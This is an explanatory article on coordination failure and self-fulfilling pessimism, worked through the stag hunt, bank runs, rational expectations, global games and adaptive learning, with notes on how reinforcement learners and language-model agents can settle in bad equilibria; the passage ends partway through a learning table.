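# Coordination failure and self-fulfilling pessimism among learning AI agents

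## How a pessimistic forecast can make itself true

A coordination failure occurs when a group ends up with a worse outcome than one it could have reached and sustained. Self-fulfilling pessimism is one cause. Each member expects little of the others and so acts cautiously, and this caution makes the low expectation come true. In a bank run, for example, a depositor who expects the others to withdraw does best to withdraw first, and if enough depositors think this way, the bank fails even if it was solvent. Economists developed most of the theory for people and firms, but the same problem arises among AI agents, which are programs that choose their own actions and adjust to what happens, whenever one agent's best choice depends on what the others will do.

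In game theory, an *agent* is anyone or anything that chooses, an *action* is one of its options, and a *payoff* is a number for how good the result is for that agent. The payoff depends on every agent's action, so an agent needs a *forecast*, an estimate of what the others will do. Its *best response* is the action with the highest average payoff if that forecast is right. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of actions, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its payoff by changing only its own action.

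### One hunt, two equilibria

The standard example is the stag hunt, which takes its name from a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each hunter decides, without seeing what the others decide, whether to help with the stag or go off after a hare. The payoffs vary from author to author. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, wrote a version for ten AI agents in which a hare pays 12 whatever the others do, and a stag pays each hunter 20 if all ten join in. A stag hunter whose hunt fails gets 0. With only two hunters, the payoffs to one of them look like this:

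| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 20 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 12 | 12 |

If both hunt stag, each gets 20, and a hunter who switched to hare would drop to 12. If both hunt hare, each gets 12, and a hunter who switched to stag alone would get nothing. In both cases, neither hunter gains by switching alone, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out, predicting that players will reach a particular equilibrium when there are several requires some process that leads them all to expect it.

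The better choice therefore depends on the forecast. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability *p*, hunting stag yields 20 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, an average of 20*p*. Hunting hare yields 12. Stag is the better choice when 20*p* > 12, or *p* > 0.6. A hunter who puts the chance at 55% should still hunt hare, despite thinking the other will probably go for the stag.

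If two hunters both think this way, they hunt hare. Each then sees that the other did not hunt stag, and has reason to lower the forecast for next time. Neither finds out that the other was nearly willing to do so. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, make the same point for groups of any size: if most hunters have low expectations, the group ends up in the worse equilibrium.

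### The better equilibrium and the safer one

All-stag is the *payoff-dominant* equilibrium because it gives every hunter a higher payoff than all-hare does. All-hare is the *risk-dominant* one because, against a partner equally likely to hunt either, stag averages 10 and hare still yields 12. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) defines the *basin of attraction* of stag as the highest probability of the partner hunting hare at which stag is still a best response. Here the basin is 0.4, and stag would be risk-dominant if it were larger than 0.5.

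The 0.6 threshold comes from two possible losses. A hunter who goes for the stag alone forgoes 12, and a hunter who walks out on a hunt that would have succeeded forgoes 20 − 12 = 8. The threshold is the loss from hunting stag alone divided by the sum of the two losses, 12/(12 + 8). If a successful stag hunt pays each hunter 30 instead of 20, walking out forgoes 18 and the threshold falls to 0.4, so stag becomes the safer choice as well as the payoff-dominant one. The threshold can also rise. Dal Bó and his co-authors give an example in which two stag hunters earn 1 each, two hare hunters earn 0, a lone hare hunter loses 1 and a lone stag hunter loses 100. Stag is still payoff-dominant, but it is worth choosing only if the partner is at least about 98% likely to join.

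Sensible agents may not pick the equilibrium that everyone prefers. Van Damme and Carlsson discuss an argument that they should, which goes back to Thomas Schelling. It holds that players know they would agree on the better equilibrium if they could talk, so they should be able to reach it without talking. The two economists are not convinced, because this comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one, when each hunter decides alone. They offer a bet as a test. You win $10,000 if another person, whom you cannot contact, accepts a similar bet, and you lose $90,000 if that person declines. They believe many people would hesitate even if the two could talk beforehand. The bet has a threshold of 0.9, meaning that you gain on average only if the other person is more than 90% likely to accept, so it is hard to call the hesitation a mistake.

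### Ten hunters

If the prize stays the same but ten hunters must all join instead of two, the condition for choosing stag is much stricter. If each of the other nine joins independently with probability *p*, all nine join with probability *p*⁹, and stag is worth choosing only if *p*⁹ is above 0.6. So *p* must be above 0.6 to the power 1/9, or about 0.945. If a hunter thinks each of the others is 90% likely to join, the hunt has a 39% chance of success, and stag yields about 7.7 on average, compared with 12 from a hare.

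The required probability is so high largely because all ten hunters must join. If eight were enough, each of the others would need to be only about 75% likely to join. The result also depends on the assumption that hunters decide independently, which theorists disagree about. Van Damme and Carlsson describe the economist Werner Güth's approach, in which each agent expects all the others to act as a bloc. The other nine hunters then count as one, so the threshold is 0.6 again, whatever the size of the group. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced risk dominance, have each agent expect the others to choose independently. On their definition, a hare must be worth more than 10 to be the risk-dominant choice for two hunters, but only more than about 3.5 for ten hunters who need unanimity.

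It is unclear which assumption suits AI agents. Ten copies of one program with the same instructions may act more like Güth's bloc than ten strangers would, though random variation in their outputs can still lead them to different choices.

### Strategic complementarity

The stag hunt works this way because it has *strategic complementarity*, meaning that an action becomes more attractive as more of the others take it. If the chance that a partner joins rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the average payoff from hunting stag rises from 10 to 14, which exceeds the 12 from hunting hare. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, distinguish this from a *spillover*, where one agent's action changes what another agent earns without necessarily changing what that agent should do. Complementarity allows a game to have several equilibria, some of which are better than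 others because of spillovers.

Strategic complementarity, where each agent's best effort rises with the effort of others, does not guarantee multiple equilibria. Suppose that in Cooper and John's model, an agent's best effort rises by half as much as everyone else's. Then a shock that leads one agent to cut an hour reduces the group's total by two hours, because the others respond to the cut and to each other's responses. (The multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.5).) The group recovers when the cause of the shock goes away. For a second equilibrium to exist, best responses must somewhere rise at least one for one with the effort of others. Only then can a group stay at a low level of effort because no member would gain by changing effort alone, even though a better equilibrium exists.

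### A stable bad equilibrium, miscoordination and collapse

Devetag and Ortmann note in *When and Why?* that some researchers use "coordination failure" to mean that a group reaches no equilibrium, while others use it to mean that the group reaches an equilibrium other than the payoff-dominant one. The difference matters here because learning agents draw opposite lessons from the two outcomes.

Ten hunters who all hunt hare earn 120 between them when they could earn 200. Each expected the others to stay away from the stag hunt, and each was right. Self-fulfilling pessimism keeps this bad equilibrium stable, and more experience of the same kind strengthens the forecast. The forecast also satisfies the economists' condition of rational expectations, under which forecasts are right on average once everyone acts on them, so testing the agents' accuracy would reveal no problem.

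If nine agents hunt stag and one hunts hare, the nine get nothing and the tenth gets 12. The group's total of 12 is a tenth of what it would have earned if all ten had been pessimistic and hunted hare. This is miscoordination, because the agents acted on incompatible forecasts, at least some of which were wrong, and several of them would change their action if they could choose again. The state is therefore unlikely to last, but while it does, the group can earn far less than in the bad equilibrium.

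Forecasts and outcomes can drive each other away from a good equilibrium until cooperation collapses. Suppose ten hunters have been catching stags, and each now puts the chance of any other hunter joining at 95%, just above the 94.5% threshold for hunting stag. After each round they correct the forecast by a fifth of its error (economists call this fraction the *gain*). Then one hunter goes after a hare by mistake. The other nine see that only eight of their nine companions joined, about 89%. Their forecasts fall by little more than one percentage point, to 93.8%, but this is below the threshold, so all nine hunt hare in the next round. The hunter who made the mistake saw all nine others join, so that hunter goes for the stag and finds nobody there. From then on everyone hunts hare, and the forecasts sink towards zero.

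The group in this example starts in the good equilibrium, miscoordinates for two rounds and settles in the bad equilibrium, even though no payoff changes. With a gain of one twentieth, the forecasts would have fallen only to 94.7%, and the hunt would have continued despite the slip.

The survey *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) gives the general result behind this example. Suppose every agent's best response is initially at or below its present action. If agents keep moving to their best responses, their actions fall steadily until they reach an equilibrium. If best responses are initially at or above present actions, actions rise steadily instead. The result extends to many gradual ways of adapting, and if a game has only one equilibrium, this kind of learning leads to it from any starting point.

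The two-player hunt also has a third equilibrium, in which each hunter picks stag with probability 0.6, giving the other the same expected payoff from stag as from hare. Vives and Vravosinos cite a proof that mixed equilibria like this one are unstable under a broad class of learning rules. In practice 0.6 is a tipping point that learners move away from in one direction or the other.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma is a different problem

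Groups also do worse than they could in the prisoner's dilemma, and the results can look the same from outside. Changing one payoff turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If a hare hunter earns 25 instead of 12 when the other hunter goes for the stag, hunting hare averages 12 + 13*p*, while hunting stag still averages 20*p*. Hunting hare is then better by 12 − 7*p*, which is at least 5 even if the other hunter is certain to hunt stag.

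In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains, defection (here, hunting hare) is better whatever the other player does, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A player can see this from its own payoffs, without forecasting the other's choice. A credible reason to expect cooperation therefore makes defection no less attractive, and something has to change the payoffs. In a stag hunt, a credible reason to expect others to hunt stag can be enough to move a group to the better equilibrium, where it stays.

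Dal Bó and colleagues note that a suitably simplified version of the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma is a stag hunt. For example, suppose the payoffs are those above, there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, and each player chooses between always defecting and cooperating until the other defects. Two conditional cooperators earn 200 each on average, and a player who always defects against one of them earns 133. Two constant defectors earn 120 each, and a conditional cooperator who meets one earns 108. Cooperation is now an equilibrium, and it is worth trying if the other player is more than about 15% likely to try it too. Mutual defection among agents that meet repeatedly may therefore reflect pessimism, even in a prisoner's dilemma.

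Some one-off problems also mix the two games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a vote in which each supporter would rather stay at home unless their vote would decide the result. Nobody voting is an equilibrium, and so is a turnout of exactly the number needed to win.

### What it means for an agent to learn

In these games, an agent learns by letting past outcomes change its later choices. It may keep an explicit forecast of what the others will do, as the ten hunters did, but it doesn't have to. A *reinforcement learner* is a program that tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that have brought high rewards. In the simplest designs, such as Q-learning, it keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. Suppose its estimates are 12 for hare and 15 for stag, and each new reward moves an action's estimate a tenth of the way towards it. Three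 failed hunts in a row lower the estimate for stag to 10.9. The program doesn't forecast what the other hunters will do, but 10.9 is what stag would be worth to an agent that put the chance of their joining at 55%. Like that agent, it switches to hare. Its estimate for stag then stays at 10.9 until it tries stag again, even if every other hunter has become willing in the meantime.

A *language-model agent* is a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it, that someone has set up to choose actions, often with tools and a memory. Its weights, the numbers set by training, usually stay fixed while it acts. In Ilami and Heydari's stag hunt, each agent receives the rules, a history of its own past actions and their outcomes, and a report of whether the last hunt succeeded and how many chose hare. Some agents also see what particular others did. The model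 replies with a choice and a reason of at most twelve words. Only the text changes between rounds, so any learning during the game has to come from how the model responds to a longer record.

A language-model agent can therefore become pessimistic in ways that a simple reinforcement learner cannot. Its training text may have left it with assumptions about how players behave in a stag hunt, and the wording of its instructions can reinforce or counter them. Ilami and Heydari's prompt states that everyone earns far more when the group coordinates on stag, which encourages optimism before the first round. A language-model agent can also revise its view of the stag without hunting it. If the record shows that nine of the ten agents hunted the stag last round, a model may infer that the hunt could succeed, whereas the reinforcement learner, which learns only from its own rewards, would just register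 another reward of zero.

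## 1937–1998: Rational expectations and the bad equilibria it allows

Economists have long asked how people who plan separately, each guessing what the others will do, can end up with plans that fit together. Hayek (1937), in *Economics and knowledge*, defined equilibrium as this fit. In his housebuilding example, brickmakers and plumbers prepare materials for some number of houses, and buyers save up for some number. They can all carry out their plans if they have the same number in mind, but otherwise somebody's plan is bound to fail, even if nothing unexpected happens.

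On this definition, correct foresight is part of what equilibrium means, not a cause of it. People need to be right only about what they will encounter while carrying out their plans. Hayek saw that an equilibrium may therefore last only because some people never get the chance to learn facts that would change their minds. The two pessimistic hunters who settled for hare were in that position.

Hayek believed that markets tend towards equilibrium, but he treated this as an empirical claim and admitted that economists knew little about how it happens. Even if tastes stay the same, each person faces others who change their decisions as they learn, and he saw no reason why these changes should ever end.

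### Forecasts that fail and forecasts that come true

John Hicks's *Value and Capital* (1939) offered a way to study an economy in which traders' forecasts conflict. Hicks divided time into weeks, as the economist David Glasner explains in *Hicks on Temporary Equilibrium* (2025). On Monday, prices settle at levels that balance that week's supply and demand, given each trader's expectations of later prices, which may differ. The next Monday, some traders find that the new prices prevent them from carrying out their plans, and they revise both plans and forecasts. Hicks called each week's position a *temporary equilibrium*.

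How prices move over the following weeks depends on how strongly traders' forecasts react to current prices. Hicks measured this by the *elasticity of expectations*, the percentage change in the expected price divided by the percentage change in the current one. Suppose prices fall by 10%. If the elasticity is 0.5, traders lower their forecasts by only 5%, so goods look cheap today and people buy. If it is 1.5, they lower their forecasts by 15% and put off buying, and prices fall further. Hicks concluded that an economy with elasticities above one and a constant interest rate is unstable.

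Disappointment can also spread through debt, which Glasner thinks Hicks neglected. In Glasner (2020), *Hayek, Hicks, Radner and four equilibrium concepts*, the process starts with people who borrowed because they expected high prices. When prices turn out low, they cut spending or sell assets, which leaves other people with less income than they expected. Unless someone else does better than expected, the shortfall grows. If enough borrowers fail to repay, their banks lose creditworthiness too.

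The forecasts in these examples were wrong, and people suffered for it. The sociologist Robert Merton studied forecasts that start out wrong and become right. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he imagined a Last National Bank that is thriving in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money, making the rumour true by the end of the next day. Those who believed the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right, although the bank would have survived for years if they had not acted on it.

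Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first. This definition fits the person who started the rumour better than someone at the back of the queue, who may be right that the bank is about to fail. Later economic models of bank runs don't require a false belief, because every depositor in them can know that the bank is sound and still have good reason to withdraw.

### The cobweb market

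Merton mentioned the opposite case in a footnote, a prophecy that changes people's behaviour so that it fails to come true. Farming provides the standard example. Farmers must decide how much to produce before they know the price they will get. The higher the price they expect, the more they produce, and the more they produce, the lower the price. In its simplest form:

price = *a* − *b* × expected price

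Here *b* is large if farmers respond strongly to the price they expect and buyers respond weakly to the actual price. The table shows two markets in which farmers expect last year's price again, one with *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 150, and the other with *b* = 1.2 and *a* = 220. In both, a forecast of 100 would produce a price of 100, but farmers begin by expecting 110.

| Year | Price when *b* = 0.5 | Price when *b* = 1.2 |
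|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 88.0 |
| 2 | 102.5 | 114.4 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 82.7 |
| 4 | 100.6 | 120.7 |
| 5 | 99.7 | 75.1 |

Each year the price lands on the opposite side of 100 from the year before, at *b* times the distance. When *b* is 0.5, the distance halves every year and the price settles toward 100. When *b* is 1.2, the distance grows by a fifth every year, and by year 13 the formula gives a price below zero. Economists call this pattern a cobweb because of the shape it makes on a graph of supply and demand.

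A real market would change long before year 13, because the farmers' mistakes follow a pattern. They expect a high price whenever the price is about to be low, and vice versa. Anyone who noticed this could make money by doing the opposite.

### Muth's solution and Radner's

Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, built his theory on this opportunity. Someone who forecast better than the farmers could profit by speculating, by running a farm or by selling forecasts. The opportunity disappears if the farmers' average forecast equals the prediction of the model itself. To find that forecast, put the same number on both sides of the equation:

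forecast = *a* − *b* × forecast, so forecast = *a* / (1 + *b*)

This gives 150/1.5 = 100 in the first market and 220/2.2 = 100 in the second. Bad weather can still push the price up, but the farmers' forecast errors average zero, and nothing they know when they plant would help predict those errors. The growing swings in the second market disappear because they came entirely from how the farmers forecast prices.

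Muth called such forecasts "rational", but he didn't suppose that farmers solve equations or that they all agree. Individual mistakes have little effect on the average forecast as long as they are not strongly correlated. AI agents could fail to meet this condition if many of them are copies of one model and make the same mistake at the same time.

Muth also had some evidence. Prices in a simple cobweb model peak every second production period, but hog price cycles were longer than that, and peaks in other commodity prices tended to be more than three periods apart. Surveys showed that firms' average forecasts were much more accurate than simple extrapolation. These forecasts also tended to move in the same direction as actual prices, while in a cobweb they move in opposite directions. Muth warned that lasting supply shocks could make the cycle lengths harder to compare. The evidence against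 the cobweb's naive farmers is stronger than the evidence for fully rational ones, and it comes from markets where people forecast the same few prices repeatedly.

Economists took little notice of the paper for about a decade. According to HET, a website on the history of economic thought, this changed when Robert Lucas and Leonard Rapping published related work that launched a new school of macroeconomics.

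In *Existence of Equilibrium of Plans, Prices, and Price Expectations*, Radner (1972) modeled traders who buy and sell goods and securities in many markets on a series of dates. They can't settle every future trade in advance, so they have to forecast prices. Radner required them all to expect the same prices after the same events. For example, they might all expect wheat to cost 5 after a drought and 3 after rain, while disagreeing about how likely a drought is. In equilibrium, each trader's plan is the best one that trader can afford, and markets clear at the prices everyone expected.

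Radner proved that such an equilibrium exists under assumptions close to those of the standard theory, in which people can make every trade in advance, provided there is some way to eliminate unprofitable firms. The proof doesn't explain how traders come to share the right forecasts or show that there is only one set of right forecasts.

### Does rational expectations assume what it should explain?

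Glasner's main criticism concerns the first of these gaps. In *Hayek, Radner and Rational-Expectations Equilibrium*, a 2018 blog post, he separates two ideas that are both called rational expectations. The first is the requirement that a model's predictions come true if its agents expect them, which he thinks any sensible model should meet. The second is the claim that real people know enough to make those predictions themselves. This claim may be false, and he thinks macroeconomists came to treat it as a rule of method instead of testing it.

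He compares the mistake to thinking that a triangle exists because its angles add up to 180 degrees. Correct forecasts are a property of equilibrium, as Hayek had said, so they can't also explain it. Buyers bid up the price of a scarce good, which explains at least roughly how prices reach the right level, but no such pressure acts directly on forecasts. In a later passage that Glasner quotes, Radner conceded that the approach seems to require "a capacity for imagination and computation far beyond what is realistic".

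Glasner objects less to Muth's model, in which farmers need to understand only one market. A reader of *Hayek and Rational Expectations* (2017), an earlier version of the post, suggested that if specialists in every market forecast their own price well, forecasts across the whole economy might be right. Glasner replied that markets affect one another, so a specialist can ignore other markets only while they are close to equilibrium, which they are not in a general slump.

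The best defence of assuming rational expectations is that people end up with them after practice. Sargent, in *Rational Expectations*, points out that people have strong incentives to forecast well, and that many of them forecast the same thing repeatedly. If they keep forecasting too high or too low, they have reason to notice and change their method. They use past outcomes to revise their forecasts until the avoidable errors are gone, and they don't need to know the model's equations to do this.

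This is a good reason to doubt that farmers would follow the second cobweb for long, but a weaker reason to trust forecasts of rare events such as bank runs, which most depositors never get to practise forecasting. The defence is also a claim about learning, so somebody has to show that the learning works. DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, complained that economists had been strangely vague about this. He noted that whether competition drives out poor forecasters depends on how costly and difficult it is to forecast well. Later work on learning produced a condition called E-stability, under which small forecast errors die out.

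Even if the learning works perfectly, it removes only the forecasts that keep turning out wrong, so self-fulfilling pessimism can survive it.

### Correct forecasts of a bad outcome

In 1922 the economist Frederick Lavington wrote that "the inactivity of all is the cause of the inactivity of each" (quoted by Glasner). In 1982 Peter Diamond built a model in which the same thing happens among people whose forecasts are correct.

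Diamond imagined an island where people live on coconuts. Picking one means climbing a tree, which takes effort, and a taboo forbids people from eating coconuts they have picked themselves. An islander with a coconut must find someone else with a coconut and swap, so climbing is worthwhile only if enough other people are climbing too.

The following numbers show how this leads to two outcomes. Suppose a swap is worth 10, a climb costs 8, and islanders discount the future at 10% a week. Let *e* be the share of islanders who are carrying coconuts, and suppose that each carrier meets a partner at a weekly rate of *e*. If *e* stays constant, someone deciding whether to climb can value a coconut at:

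10 × *e* / (*e* + 0.1)

When half the islanders carry coconuts, a coconut is worth 8.3 and climbing is worthwhile. When 40% do, it is worth exactly 8, and below that share it isn't worth the climb. If searchers find a tree once every two weeks on average and always climb, the share of carriers settles at one half, where as many people pick coconuts each week as trade them away. At that share, everyone was right to climb. But if nobody climbs, there is nobody to trade with, so staying on the ground is also the right choice.

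The island can stay in a bad equilibrium even though it has plenty of trees and nobody on it is lazy or mistaken. Economists have read the model as an account of unemployment, in which a firm hires only if it expects customers, who are mostly people hired by other firms. An economy could then have more than one "natural" rate of unemployment, and the one it settles at could depend on where it started.

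Cooper and John showed that Diamond's island and several other models of weak demand all combine spillovers with strategic complementarity. A person who climbs for a coconut makes trade quicker for everyone else and also gives them more reason to climb. No individual can bring about the busier equilibrium, because a person who climbs when nobody else does has no one to trade with.

Correct forecasts can also depend on something that has no effect on payoffs. Two hunters might both hunt stag on clear days and hares on cloudy ones, even though clouds affect neither animal. With the payoffs from the earlier stag hunt, each gets 20 on a clear day and 12 on a cloudy one. If 70% of days are clear, each averages 17.6, less than the 20 they would get by always hunting stag. Yet each predicts the other perfectly and would get less by acting differently alone. David Cass and Karl Shell studied such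 equilibria, called *sunspot equilibria*, in 1983. As Glasner observes, they require people's expectations to converge. The theory doesn't explain how the hunters came to agree that a cloud means hare.

### A run on a sound bank

Also in 1983, Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of a bank run. Suppose 100 people each have 1 to invest in an asset that returns 2 if they hold it to the end and 1 if they sell early. They know that 25 of them will need their money early, but not which 25. Someone investing alone would get 1 if they needed the money early and 2 otherwise.

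A bank can offer better protection by promising 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 depositors who need their money early withdraw it, the bank pays out 32. The remaining 68 doubles to 136, which gives the other 75 about 1.81 each. A cautious saver may well accept 1.81 instead of 2 if they don't need the money early, in return for 1.28 instead of 1 if they do.

The trouble is that the bank can't tell who really needs the money. If a fraction *f* of depositors withdraw early, it must sell assets worth 1.28*f* for each unit deposited, and each person who waits receives:

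2 × (1 − 1.28*f*) / (1 − *f*)

Someone who doesn't need the money should wait as long as this is more than 1.28. Multiplying out gives 2 − 2.56*f* > 1.28 − 1.28*f*, so 0.72 > 1.28*f*. Waiting is therefore better only if *f* is less than 0.5625, meaning that fewer than 56.25% of depositors withdraw.

| Depositors who withdraw early | Payment to each who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.81 |
| 50 | 1.44 |
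| 56 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 1.26 |
| 70 | 0.69 |
| 79 or more | 0 |

Besides the 25 people who will withdraw in any case, up to 31 others can withdraw needlessly without giving anyone else a reason to do the same. A depositor who expects 32 or more needless withdrawals should withdraw too. If everyone expects this, they ask for a total of 128, but the bank can raise only 100. It pays 78 of them in full and runs out during the next payment. Anyone who waits gets nothing, so withdrawing is the best response when everyone else withdraws.

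Both outcomes are equilibria, and the depositors' forecasts are right in both. Unlike the people who believed Merton's rumour, these depositors need not be wrong about the bank's assets at any stage. They can all know that the bank would pay 1.81 to those who wait if only the 25 withdrew. The run also does real damage, because the bank sells assets for 1 that would soon have been worth 2.

Deposit insurance removes the bad equilibrium. If the government guarantees the promised 1.81 to depositors who wait, anyone who doesn't need the money early does better by waiting, whatever the other depositors do. Even someone who is sure there will be a run leaves the money in the bank. In the model, no run occurs and the government never has to pay. The guarantee works only if depositors believe it, and a government that can raise taxes is easier to believe than a private insurer with limited funds.

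A bank could also promise to allow only 25 early withdrawals. People who can wait would then know that 68 will remain invested, and would have no reason to rush. This works when the bank knows how many people will need their money early. If the number is uncertain, the limit may prevent some of those people from withdrawing.

Merton thought that changing institutions was a better cure for self-fulfilling prophecies than telling people they were wrong, and bank failures were part of his evidence. An average of 635 US banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the four years around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the country introduced federal deposit insurance, the average was 28. Insurance doesn't explain the whole fall, because other banking laws changed at the same time, many weak banks had already closed, and the economy recovered. But the model still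 predicts a fall this large.

### How small differences in information can leave one outcome

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a sound bank can fail, but the model doesn't predict when. In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme traced this kind of uncertainty to the assumption that every player knows the payoffs exactly, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know this, and so on. They studied games in which each player instead sees the payoffs with a small private error, and called them *global games*.

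In a variant of the two-hunter stag hunt, a shared stag is still worth 20 to each hunter and a lone attempt 0, but the value of a hare varies from day to day. The hunters initially consider any value over a wide range equally likely. Each then makes a separate, private estimate, which may be slightly too high or too low. If both knew the exact value and it lay between 0 and 20, the game would have two equilibria. With private estimates it has only one, for the following reasons.

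1. A hunter whose estimate is above 20 hunts hare, because a hare is then worth more than a share of the stag even if the other hunter is certain to help.
2. Now consider an estimate of exactly 20. The other hunter's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower, so there is at least a 50% chance that the other will hunt hare. Going for the stag is worth at most 10 on average, and the hare is worth about 20. The hunter chooses hare, and would do the same at an estimate slightly below 20.
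3. Each hunter can work this out about the other. The range of estimates at which both hunt hare therefore extends a little below 20, and the same argument applies at its new lower edge. A hunter there again faces at least a 50% chance of being alone with the stag. The edge keeps moving down as long as the hare is worth more than 10.
4. The argument also works from the other end. If catching a hare is more trouble than it's worth, its value is below 0, and both hunters go for the stag. A hunter at the upper edge of this range has at least a 50% chance of company, so the stag is worth at least 10. This edge moves up until the hare is also worth 10.

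The two edges meet at 10. Both hunters go for the stag when their estimates are below 10 and for hares when their estimates are above it. They might choose differently only when their estimates are very close to 10. Smaller errors add steps to the argument, but the edges still meet at 10 even when the errors are tiny.

In the original game a hare was worth 12. Two hunters with very accurate estimates of that value would both be sure that it was close to 12 and that cooperating would get them 20 each, yet they would still hunt hare. Carlsson and van Damme's result therefore favours the risk-dominant equilibrium over the payoff-dominant one.

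Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the idea in 1998 to speculators who attack a fixed exchange rate. If everyone could see the exact state of the economy, then under a range of conditions the currency would fall if enough speculators sold it and survive if they didn't. When each speculator has slightly different information, the currency falls if the economy is weaker than a single threshold and survives if it is stronger.

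A simplified bank shows where the threshold comes from. Each of the bank's many lenders receives 12 for withdrawing, 20 for staying if the bank survives, and 0 for staying if it fails. The bank's strength, *s*, is the largest share of lenders it can lose without failing. Each lender has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of *s* and withdraws if the estimate is low enough.

A lender whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off has no idea whether the others have mostly seen higher or lower numbers, so any share of lenders withdrawing, from none to all, is equally likely. If the bank can survive losing a share *s*, its chance of surviving is also *s*. Staying is worth 20*s* and withdrawing is worth 12, so the two are equal when *s* is 0.6. With accurate estimates, nearly everyone withdraws if *s* is clearly below 0.6, and nearly everyone stays if it is clearly above.

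Some of the runs below this threshold make sense, because if *s* is below 0, the bank will fail even if nobody withdraws. Between 0 and 0.6 the runs are inefficient. A bank that could survive losing half its lenders loses nearly all of them, and they get 12 each when they could all have had 20.

A government can lower the threshold by guaranteeing deposits. Suppose it guarantees 8 to anyone who stays with a bank that fails. Staying is then worth 20*s* + 8(1 − *s*), which equals 12 when *s* is one third, so the guarantee prevents every run on banks with strengths between one third and 0.6. A guarantee of the full 12 lowers the threshold to 0 and leaves only the runs on banks that would have failed anyway.

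The result depends on people relying mainly on their private information. If they all see the same accurate news report, they are less uncertain about what the others have seen, and two equilibria can return. Market prices can have the same effect, because everyone sees them and they reflect what traders know. George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning showed in 2006 that when private information is precise enough, prices can become so informative that the single threshold disappears.

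## 1982–2025: Forecasters who learn from past outcomes

Sargent's defence holds that people reach rational expectations through practice, but this has to be shown. Measuring a table repeatedly gives a good estimate because measuring doesn't change the table's length. When people forecast prices, however, they trade on their forecasts, and their trades move the price. The new price then enters the records they use to make their next forecasts.

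In 1982 the economist Margaret Bray studied this loop in a market where traders use past data to estimate how an asset's price is related to its return. Marcet and Sargent (1989), in *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models*, extended the analysis to a class of models. Muth and Radner had asked which forecasts are consistent with the outcomes they bring about, and on Diamond's island, or in a bank, more than one forecast is. By then the question was which of these forecasts, if any, people will arrive at when they start with wrong ones and correct them as they go.

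### From forecast to outcome

People in these models have a *perceived law of motion*, a rule that they believe generates the outcomes. It may be as simple as "the price varies randomly around some average", in which case they only have to estimate the average. The *actual law of motion* is the rule that generates the outcomes when people act on their beliefs. Economists write *T* for the map from the perceived law to the actual one. In the simplest case, if people forecast *m* on average, the outcome is *T*(*m*) plus some noise. In a rational-expectations equilibrium, *T*(*m*) = *m*, so the perceived law is true when people believe it.

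Adaptive learners revise their forecasts like this:

new forecast = old forecast + gain × (outcome − old forecast)

If the gain is 1/*t* in period *t*, the forecast is the average of all outcomes so far. Economists call this *least-squares learning*, because an average is the simplest least-squares estimate. A constant gain gives more weight to recent outcomes, which helps when the world changes, but the forecast keeps fluctuating with recent noise. Moll (2024) points out in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* that reinforcement learning uses updates of the same form. The program that moved its estimate for stag a tenth of the way towards each new reward used this rule with a gain of 0.1.

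When the gain is small, the average forecast closely follows a differential equation:

d*m*/dτ = *T*(*m*) − *m*

Here τ is a notional time in which learning proceeds smoothly. Forecasts rise when outcomes exceed them and fall when outcomes fall short. Marcet and Sargent showed that whether the perceived and actual laws converge depends on an equation of this kind. An equilibrium is *E-stable* (expectationally stable) if forecasts that start close to it return to it under the equation. With a single forecast, this means the slope of *T* at the equilibrium must be less than one. If people forecast 0.01 above the equilibrium, the outcome must rise by less than 0.01, so that it falls short of their forecast. George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja set out the condition for a wide range of models in a 2001 book.

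The convergence proofs describe what happens eventually, and Moll warns that convergence can take a long time. Sargent had reservations about these learning rules as descriptions of how people learn in real time, though he liked them as a way to choose among equilibria.

### Two groups that learn at different speeds

Suppose people are deciding whether to join a project that is worth joining only if enough others do. Let *m* be the average forecast of the share who will join, and let the share who actually join be:

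*T*(*m*) = 3*m*² − 2*m*³

Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 come true. But when the average forecast is 0.4, only 35% of people join, and when it is 0.6, 65% join. The slope of *T* is 6*m* − 6*m*², which is 0 at *m* = 0 and *m* = 1, and 1.5 at *m* = 0.5. The equilibria at 0 and 1 are therefore E-stable, and the one at 0.5 is a tipping point.

Half the people start with a forecast of 0.30 and half, the optimists, start with 0.65, so the average is 0.475. Everyone has a gain of 0.5 in the first three columns of forecasts and outcomes below, but the optimists have a gain of only 0.1 in the last three.

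| Period | Pessimists (gain 0.5) | Optimists (gain 0.5) | Outcome | Pessimists (gain 0.5) | Optimists (gain 0.1) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.650 | 0.463 | 0.300 | 0.650 | 0.463 |
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.556 | 0.453 | 0.381 | 0.631 | 0.509 |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.505 | 0.442 | 0.445 | 0.619 | 0.548 |
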